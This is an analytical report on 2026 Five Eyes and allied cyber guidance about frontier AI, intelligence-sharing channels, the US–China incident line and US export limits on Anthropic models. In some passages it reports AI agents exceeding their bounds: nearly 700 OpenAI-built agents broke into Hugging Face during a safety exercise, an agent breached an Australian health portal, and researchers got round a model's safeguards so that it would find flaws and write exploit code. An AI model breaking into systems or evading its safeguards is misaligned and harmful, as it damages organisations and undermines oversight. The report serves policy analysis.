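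The guidance of 1 May 2026 concerns AI agents, and the agencies describe its leadership differently. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* that it had "joined" Australia's agency, which suggests an Australian lead. CISA (2026) listed itself first and the Australian agency second. The law firm A&O Shearman also listed CISA first in its headline, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

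The earlier guides dealt mostly with people who attack an AI system or tamper with its data. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, the 2026 guide also covers risks from the behaviour of AI agents themselves. TechInformed reported that the guide advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In covering these risks, the series comes closest to discussing loss of control, though the agencies treat them as a practical matter of permissions and supervision within one organisation.

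By October the agencies' guidance had extended to everyday operations, including token consumption. AI companies often charge by the token, so a customer's bill grows with use. AI agents use many tokens because they reprocess earlier material at each step. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes two attacks that exploit this. In a "denial-of-tokens" attack, someone uses up an organisation's allowance so that legitimate users lose access, while in a "denial-of-wallet" attack, the attacker tries to run up the bill.

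The agencies advised organisations to reserve AI capacity for cyber defence and to slow down routine uses, such as drafting email, when demand is high. They also advised operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual methods ready in case the AI becomes unavailable. In 2023 the agencies had worried about whether companies would build AI securely, and by 2026 they were also planning for organisations that could not easily work without it.

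The October guide kept "AI" in its title despite President Trump's September order on "super intelligence", perhaps because Canada published the guide. In November, the American agency CISA wrote of "super intelligence (SI) agents" in its own alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).

### The statement of 22 June 2026

Six officials from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne for Britain. Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, and David Imbordino, head of the NSA's Cyber Security Directorate, signed for the United States.

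The statement is three pages long and contains little technical language. The officials told boards and executives that cyber risk was "a core business risk and leadership responsibility". They said leaders should give their cyber security staff authority and money, and find out whether their defences would work during a real attack.

Most headlines came from two sentences near the beginning. The officials wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", transforming both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

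The officials' statement is imprecise, so a reader cannot easily say what would prove it wrong. "Months" could mean three or twenty, and "transforming" could mean a sudden collapse of defences or a steady rise in the number of attacks. The officials did not say who anticipated the change, what the industry expected or what would have happened by the end of those months. They also used none of the likelihood terms that the NCSC uses in its formal assessments.

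The officials put the claim more modestly near the end, writing that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". This version is easier to defend, because after the British AI Security Institute's April results for Claude Mythos Preview, a company that had last reviewed its risks in early 2025 was working from old information. ASD used only the modest version in its summary.

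The officials recommended five practical actions:

1. Reduce the attack surface, meaning the parts of a network that an outsider can reach. Systems that do not need a connection should not have one.
2. Install security updates faster, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Limit who can enter critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
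5. Prepare for break-ins by testing response plans and training staff.

They also told organisations to use AI for defence, for example to find flaws earlier or notice unusual activity.

The statement contains no figures, cases, sources or names of models. The officials wrote that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively" but gave no example, although Anthropic had described a suspected Chinese campaign the previous November. They also left out the NCSC's 2025 forecast about software flaws and the British institute's tests of Mythos, which would have supported their case. This evidence was already public, so secrecy cannot explain its omission. The agencies may have wanted a short text for busy executives or preferred not to single out a company.

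Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) connected the warning to officials' growing concern about Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The link is plausible, especially as the American government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models earlier that month, but it remains an inference about what prompted the statement.

The officials placed almost all of the work on organisations that might be attacked. They also demanded that products be secure by design and by default, and ended by calling on industry, "including vendors", to act, but these demands apply to any software company. They did not ask AI developers to delay a release, test models before selling them, restrict dangerous abilities or slow down development.

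That choice fits the agencies' job, and the rules on policy advocacy may have discouraged them from going further. But it doesn't show readers all the options. If frontier models make attacks much easier, a government could also try to influence who gets the models and when, as the American government was doing that same month. The omission isn't evidence that the six officials opposed such measures.

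The officials also wrote only about human adversaries who use AI. But by October, one of the signatory agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate, had written in its annual threat report that new threats had emerged "from the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

### The wrong author in the press

Some news organisations credited the statement to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, which had no part in it. NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'* named the council and wrote that the alliance's "intelligence oversight bodies" had issued the warning. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) also named the council and called it an alliance of intelligence and security agencies.

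The council is a forum for the oversight bodies that check whether intelligence agencies obey the law. They meet to exchange views and compare oversight methods. According to its Australian member, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS), the council also includes Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office and the office of the US intelligence community's inspector general. None of the six signatories belongs to any of these bodies, and the copies on the agencies' own websites do not mention the council.

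The warning came from the agencies responsible for cyber defence, and there is no public sign that an overseer reviewed it. Wrongly attributing it to independent watchdogs makes it seem like stronger evidence, because readers could reasonably think that someone outside the agencies had examined the secret material and found it convincing.

The five countries had already been publishing AI guidance together for more than two years when Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called their warning "unprecedented". The urgent language and the agency heads' appeal to company boards were more unusual than the cooperation.

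### Old advice and the agencies' answer

Reuters called the statement "light on details" and reported that it mostly repeated core advice, such as repairing faulty software quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need a connection. The trade publication Piracy Monitor observed in *"Five Eyes" security agencies want closer scrutiny to AI* that officials had given similar warnings for years about piracy and the electrical grid. SiliconANGLE had made a similar complaint about the first guidelines in *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023), describing them as "common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held principles.

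The officials had anticipated this, writing that the five actions "are not new, but are now urgent". On this view, AI has made old weaknesses more dangerous without changing what a defender should do about them. A company that takes two months to install an update may have been safe enough when attackers needed three months to exploit the flaw, but would be vulnerable if they needed two days.

Events in the autumn supported the agencies' emphasis on basic precautions. Attackers had adopted frameworks such as ARTEX, which began as legitimate tools for testing a network's defences. Britain's NCSC found that these frameworks mostly exploited simple weaknesses such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. CISA wrote in its alert that the frameworks let attackers target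 more organisations faster, but did not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they exploited.

They may still be too slow. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Roth's solution takes the first of the five actions much further, by removing every service, account and connection that an organisation cannot justify.

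The officials' June statement said defenders "must do the same" as adversaries and use AI, but it did not mention that this is riskier for defenders. In September Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's NCSC, called it an "inconvenient truth" that defenders cannot simply use AI as attackers do. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something, but a hospital or bank may lose a service it depends on. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes his conclusion that the threat will grow while automated defence "might struggle to keep up". He recommended starting with low-risk tasks, often ones where the AI only advises a person. Executives who read only the June statement could have expected quicker help from AI than Chismon did.

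Security vendors were more welcoming. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Graeme Stewart of Check Point agreed with the assessment and called for a global coalition, and that Andy Ward of Absolute Security warned that Britain "risks sleepwalking into deeper vulnerabilities" without AI-powered defences. Both companies gain when customers take such warnings seriously, so their agreement adds little independent support.

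### What had happened five months later

By the end of November 2026, part of the June warning looked right. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI attack frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, though it did not disclose how many. The cyber security company Infrawatch was tracking 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 host computers. These figures count installations rather than attacks, and some of the users may be legitimate testers.

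The Australian Signals Directorate reported issuing more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity over the year, 80 per cent more than the year before. The increase is hard to interpret, because an agency can also issue more warnings when it gets better at detecting attacks.

The larger claim, that AI would fundamentally transform offensive capabilities, was still uncertain. On 16 November, almost five months after the statement, Google's threat intelligence group wrote that it expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. If Google was right, the most serious change was still ahead but would come within about eight to eleven months of the statement, which is consistent with the officials' timeline of "months".

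### Whether organisations follow the guidance

The agencies' announcements do not report how many organisations follow their guidance. In 2023 the NCSC and CISA committed to reviewing the guidelines regularly and invited feedback on how organisations had implemented them. CISA recommended the same guidelines again in April 2024, but did not report how many developers had adopted them. The June 2026 statement includes no figures on how quickly organisations patch or how many still run unsupported systems, so it provides no baseline for measuring improvement.

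The November incidents show that many organisations had not taken basic precautions, since attackers were still getting in with default passwords, but they do not show that the guidance failed. Agencies mostly hear about organisations that attackers break into. A company that read the statement and closed an exposed system in July would not appear in incident counts. It may also have closed the system for another reason, such as pressure from an insurer.

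A fairer test would track the same organisations before and after a publication, recording how many systems they expose to the internet and how long they take to install important updates. Outsiders can measure much of this by scanning the internet. Even then, the effect of one statement would be hard to separate from that of the news about Mythos, which reached many of the same executives in the same months.

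CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies and require them to show what they have done. Its November alert referred readers to one of these, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets out how to prioritise security updates by risk. Private companies, the main audience of the June statement, can use the same method but do not have to.

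## Informal and wider channels between national agencies

Joint documents are the visible part of the contact between national agencies. Much of the rest is informal, meaning that no treaty obliges anyone to share information. Officials share it because they trust their counterparts, because their agencies have done so for years, or because they have signed a non-binding arrangement. For example, a British official who learns of a dangerous software flaw can call a colleague in Paris within the hour, but France has no legal grounds for complaint if she decides not to.

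Even when agencies cooperate informally, they sign memoranda, label what they send and expect partners to respect the labels. The UKUSA Agreement is non-binding, yet its members, the Five Eyes, share intercepted communications by default. The European Union's channels are wider than those of the Five Eyes but more formal, because it has written some of its cyber cooperation into law.

### Liaison officers and agency heads

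The NSA keeps a senior liaison officer in London, and GCHQ keeps one with the NSA. A liaison officer represents the home agency, passes on its questions and explains its reports. An official on secondment instead works in the partner's teams and takes instructions from them. CISA sent its first attaché to London in 2022.

Liaison officers handle classified reports, early drafts and questions that nobody wants to put in a formal request. They can often get an answer the same day because they already have the clearances and know whom to ask. For AI, they are probably most useful for getting context, such as how testers arrived at a score.

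Agency heads also deal with each other directly. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on the United States, the heads of MI6 and GCHQ and the deputy head of MI5 flew to Washington. In October 2023 the FBI's director hosted the heads of the other four Five Eyes countries' domestic security services in California, where they jointly warned about the theft of technology, including AI. By phone, agency heads can settle questions in minutes that their staff lack the authority to decide, such as whether to show a sensitive report to a third country. These calls may also leave little record for an overseer to examine later.

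### Networks of incident response teams

An incident response team handles break-ins and software flaws for a country, company or university. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990, connects several hundred of these teams worldwide. Existing members must sponsor a new team, so membership shows that other teams have vouched for it. Teams exchange technical descriptions of flaws, signs of an attack and, above all, names and telephone numbers. A team can use these contacts to reach the right engineer within minutes, though members don't have to respond.

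The International Watch and Warning Network is smaller and much less visible. It began in 2004 with 15 countries, including the Five Eyes countries, France, Germany and Japan. Member governments share warnings and technical information, but they publish so little about the network that outsiders cannot judge how quickly it works or whether it has dealt with a flaw found by AI.

The EU's CSIRTs Network ("computer security incident response teams") is based on a 2016 directive and its successor. It brings together the teams that member states appoint and the team that protects the EU's own institutions, and ENISA runs its secretariat. From 11 September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is due to require manufacturers to send a first warning to a national team and ENISA within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The national team then passes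 the warning to other affected countries, but may delay for security reasons.

That 24-hour duty does not cover flaws that an AI model has found but no attacker has used. Frontier models are making such discoveries more common, and Europe, much like everywhere else, relies on manufacturers to report them voluntarily.

### The G7 group and the AI testing institutes

The G7's cyber security working group brings together agencies from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States for work that takes months rather than hours. In 2025 the German and Italian agencies led its work on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of the components, models and data that went into a system. A hospital that hears of a flaw in one component can use the list to check whether its AI tools contain that component.

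The institutes that test AI models have had their own network since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they removed "safety" from its name and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

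The San Diego discussions led to a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. The members had finished their first full guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the time they next met, in Seoul that summer, about seven months after San Diego. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs.

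The network's published work covers methods, and its members are cautious about disclosing results. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible but also for "selective disclosure", meaning withholding material such as cyber datasets and methods of defeating safeguards. A member can therefore follow the network's guide without telling the others which flaw a model found.

Members also want different things from the network. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American government describes its aims as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. Those aims allow technical cooperation with allies but make the network an unlikely place for talks with China, which is not a member.

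### Originator control and the Traffic Light Protocol

Agencies use different rules for secret intelligence and for ordinary technical warnings. Secret intelligence is subject to originator control, so if GCHQ wants to show France an NSA report, it must ask the NSA first. The NSA can agree, refuse or supply a "tearline", a shorter version that leaves out how it obtained the information. The rule also covers information copied into new documents, so a British analyst who copies one sentence from the report into a long paper cannot send that paper to France without permission.

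An agency that lost control of its reports would soon stop sharing them, because one careless partner could expose an informant or a wiretap. But anyone who wants to pass a report on has to find the agency that first supplied it and wait for permission, even at a weekend or when only one line is useful.

Incident response teams mostly use the Traffic Light Protocol, which British officials devised in the early 2000s and FIRST now maintains. The sender chooses one of five labels to show how widely the information may be shared, and a recipient who wants to share it more widely must ask the sender.

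| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals the sender gave it to |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The protocol is not a classification system, and breaking it is not in itself a crime. A team that ignores a label mainly risks being left out the next time information is shared. That risk matters to a national agency that depends on its contacts, but it does little to deter someone who expects to use a leaked flaw once.

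### Following one flaw

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, had taken control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run. The institute had planted no route for them to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models also benefited from an unplanned mistake in the network's router, which let them disguise their connections as internal ones and skip a stage of the attack.

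That mistake existed only in the simulation. Suppose a model finds a similar flaw in a commercial router used in thousands of offices, and the institute tells Britain's NCSC on a Monday morning. The example below is invented, but it uses the rules described above.

The NCSC confirms the flaw and contacts the manufacturer. It then sends a technical description, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, to its four Five Eyes partners. This takes a few hours, because the British own the information and the staff know each other. The NCSC leaves out which model found the flaw, since it is unreleased and the institute has promised the model's developer confidentiality.

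On Monday evening the NSA replies that a foreign intelligence service is already using the flaw. The NCSC now wants to warn the French and German national cyber security agencies, ANSSI and BSI, because power companies in both countries use the router. It can send its own description at once, but it cannot mention the foreign service, because that information belongs to the NSA. An NSA officer writes a tearline containing only the fact that attackers are using the flaw and a list of the traces they leave. The NSA clears it on Tuesday afternoon.

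ANSSI cannot yet warn the power companies, because the British label restricts the description to ANSSI's own staff. ANSSI asks the NCSC to change the label to TLP:AMBER, so that it can tell the companies it serves. The NCSC agrees on Wednesday and also sends the relabelled description to its contacts in Japan and Singapore. The NCSC would have to relax the label again to share the description with the whole CSIRTs Network or FIRST, and it waits because the manufacturer has no fix ready.

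Most other countries learn of the flaw when the manufacturer publishes the patch. Attackers learn of it then too, and can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what changed, so these countries have to install the patch while attackers are already studying it.

None of these delays is unreasonable on its own, but AI makes them more harmful. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so these figures are not a forecast for real attacks. Still, 15.4 hours is less than the approval time for the imaginary tearline. Secrecy also offers less protection when a second model, in another country, may find the same flaw independently.

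### What agencies outside the Five Eyes have published

France's ANSSI published a risk analysis of AI systems in February 2025, before the AI summit in Paris, and foreign agencies including Canada's cyber centre endorsed it. A year later, ANSSI wrote in a summary of the threat from generative AI that no AI system had yet proved able to carry out every stage of a cyber attack by itself. The Zero Energy result casts some doubt on that judgement, although taking over a small simulated network is not the same as attacking a defended company.

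ANSSI is also one of the bodies behind INESIA, the French institute in the testing network. As its contribution to the network's work in 2026, INESIA advised testers with little time or computing power to start from the decision a test is meant to inform, run light tests first, and run more thorough ones only if those show something.

Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI jointly published design principles in August 2025 for systems built on large language models. The principles follow a "zero trust" approach, in which no part of a system, including the model, gets access merely because it is inside the system. In December 2025 BSI also signed guidance on using AI in industrial control systems that the American and Australian agencies led. Germany takes part in the testing network only through the EU.

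ENISA has estimated how much phishing is done with AI support. In May 2025 it also opened a European database of software vulnerabilities, which gives EU countries a source that does not depend on American funding.

In Asia, the testing institutes have been more visible on frontier AI than the intelligence services. In March 2025, Japan's institute updated its guide to red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published draft advice on securing AI agents in October 2025. Singapore's testing institute later wrote the network's paper on testing a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it, including how to build a realistic test environment. South Korea's National Intelligence Service signed the 2023 guidelines on building AI securely, and the country's institute belongs to the network that met in Seoul in 2026.

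Most of these publications are about using or testing AI safely. They do not show that the agencies had early access to the leading American models, and they contain few forecasts tied to specific dates, like those of Britain's NCSC. A government that can test a model only after its release can still write good advice on permissions and passwords, but it has less to offer when partners exchange early findings.

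### The US–China incident channel

The widest gap in these networks is between the United States and China. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and their leaders agreed on new talks when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. SCMP (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry then announced that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

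On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed it the next day in nearly the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which give little further detail. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other.

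Recent accidents show why a channel would be useful. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack by the NSA. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

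An American official could use a telephone line to say that an intrusion was an accident, but a government caught in a deliberate attack would say the same. Computer logs could help support the claim, but sharing them might reveal how a company's model works or how a ministry detected the intrusion. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

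Triolo also said that each government would first need rules requiring its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no complete set of such rules. Reporting under the October practices from CAISI, the NSA and CISA is voluntary, so Washington might learn of an accident at an American company from Beijing.

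Experts disagree about where to set the threshold for using the line. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised entry into websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce more false alarms, but it would also give officials practice with the line before a real crisis.

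Chinese commentary has been more specific than either government. In September, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the November talks might cover, drawing on conversations with people involved on the Chinese side. It proposed that the two countries define what counts as a major risk, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report. These terms would make reporting through an informal channel closer to an obligation, and nothing the White House has published suggests that it has agreed to them.

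The record from November is limited. On 10 November Bessent said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks but did not mention the channel.

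Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and to bar AI from taking major military action on its own. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officials had scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November to work out details.

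There is no public evidence that the channel had carried a message by early December 2026, or was ready to, so for now it is best described as a promise to build one. The governments could have used it secretly, but staff at both ends would need to know what counts as an incident, and the public record contains no agreed definition.

Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade talks, which were used to prepare the dialogue. This gives the channel powerful sponsors, but neither man runs an agency that would detect an AI accident. The arrangement also ties the channel to other disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. During an earlier dispute, in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

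### What informality costs

Research on intelligence cooperation helps explain why agencies prefer informal channels and where these fail. James Igoe Walsh's *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010) treats sharing as a bargain in which each side fears that the other will leak, distort or hold back information. Repeated personal contact reduces that fear, as does a hierarchy in which the stronger partner can supervise what the weaker one does.

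Walsh's account predates modern AI but fits it well. The American government has influence over who sees the leading models, and its allies have little to withhold in return. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said British testers' access rests on a long relationship of trust, but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about whether that access will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Such a relationship can be fast and frank for years and then change because of another government's decision.

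Accountability has lagged behind this cooperation. Richard Aldrich argued in *Global Intelligence Co-operation versus Accountability* (2009) that agencies had learned to work across borders while their overseers remained national. In 2018 the oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland warned of the same gap, because each could examine only its own country's side of an exchange. The gap is wider where governments apply originator control to overseers too.

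In *Intelligence Communities, Peer Constraints, and the Law* (2016), Ashley Deeks argues that intelligence agencies restrain each other, because one with strict laws may refuse to help a partner that ignores them. This restraint probably works better against familiar abuses, such as mistreatment of prisoners, than for AI. Agencies have no shared rule on how long they may keep quiet about a flaw that an AI model has found, so a partner has no clear breach to object to.

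Agencies could record who told whom about a serious flaw, and when, and show the record to overseers afterwards. Keeping the record would take a few minutes and need not slow the first call. Overseers could then check whether an agency delayed a warning for good reason or forgot somebody.

Exclusion is harder to fix because some of it is sensible. Since 2021 China has required makers of technology products to report newly discovered security flaws to its industry ministry within two days, so a warning shared with a Chinese company could reach the state before a patch exists. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But hospitals in excluded countries use the same routers and operating systems as everyone else, and an attacker can use those hospitals' computers to reach other targets.

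Many countries are missing from these channels because nobody has built the relationship. Kenya is the only African member of the AI testing network, and no Latin American country belongs to it. Agencies could help these countries without sharing the details of a flaw, by telling them in advance which product will get an urgent repair and on what day. Even that gives attackers a hint about where to look, so the notice would have to come shortly before the repair.

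## Limits on what allies share about frontier models

The Five Eyes agencies share intercepted communications by default, but none of them owns a frontier model. Britain or Australia can test one only if a company, usually an American one, gives them access and the American government allows it. In June 2026 the United States restricted access to two leading models for all foreign users, with no exception for its closest allies.

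### The restriction of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

On 12 June, at 5.21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), he ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Some later accounts date the shutdown to 13 June, but the company announced it on 12 June.

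*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the measure as a licence requirement, which is more exact than "ban", the usual term in news reports. Commerce imposed it through an "is informed" letter, which officials use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without issuing a general rule. In principle, Anthropic could have applied for a licence to serve an allied agency.

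Lutnick cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, from the Export Administration Regulations, covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. But the licence requirement applied to all countries, not just countries of concern, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve GCHQ.

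It also applied inside the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that an American business could be affected if its foreign employees used the models indirectly, for example through an internal programming tool.

The legal basis was new and open to challenge. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

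### Why the government acted, and how the restriction ended

The government gave no official public explanation at the time, according to a news report on the *Lawmakers demand answers* page of Rep. Liccardo's office. Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

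Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, so they are not independent evidence, but they are specific enough for a government tester to repeat.

American officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the hours before the letter. One official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have wanted a quick promise while the company wanted to see the details first.

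The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models* suggested that the administration had used export law as a convenient weapon against a company it disliked, and that controlling foreign access may not have been the main aim. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes this plausible. However, DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, so its concern was not only with Anthropic, although it gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

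The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic announced that day that access to both models was "restored", but the day before, it had said that Mythos 5 was back only for a set of American organisations. It was still working with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*.

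### Which agencies kept access

The answer differs for each agency, partly because three models were involved: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the older Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners had been using. Lutnick's order did not cover Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected.

| Body | Before 12 June | During the restriction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA (United States) | Used versions of Mythos | Parts lost Mythos 5 but may have kept earlier versions | The loss was temporary |
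| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release | Lost access, according to press reports; a minister did not say | Reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release in September |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Welcomed an offer of Mythos Preview | Unclear whether it could use the Preview | Australian agencies had not regained Mythos by early July |
| ENISA (European Union) | Invited to join Glasswing | Told it would not get access | Began testing Mythos 5 in September, without access to 5.1 |

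Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the order, according to two unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them said that some analysts had been told they would lose access. A journalist at The Economist, citing an American official, wrote that the agency's red teams had relied on Project Glasswing for their authority to use the model. If so, an order meant to keep the model from foreign spies also cut off some of the Americans who test defences against those spies.

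In Britain, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. Several headlines about Britain being "cut off" left out this early access. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that peers asked her about working with American counterparts and about getting the controls lifted. She replied that the government was in touch with Washington and that both models were unavailable worldwide. She did not say whether the institute still had access through a copy or a private connection.

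The Australian record is less clear. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reported that around 3 June the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) welcomed Anthropic's decision to extend Mythos Preview to the Australian government and companies. A month later the same publication wrote that Australian agencies had not regained access to Mythos, but did not explain why they would have lost the Preview. Anthropic may have withdrawn more access than the order required, or the Australians may not have started using the model.

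Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later. According to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*, an ENISA spokesperson said the agency was invited to join Glasswing and then told it would no longer receive access. ENISA therefore seems never to have had working access. Some companies kept the Preview throughout, and Anthropic did not publish its criteria for access.

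The order restricted the use of models, but no report describes it as barring the NSA or CAISI from telling allies what they had learned from earlier tests. Ten days after the letter, officials from all five countries signed their joint statement on frontier AI, so at least that kind of cooperation continued.

### How allied governments responded

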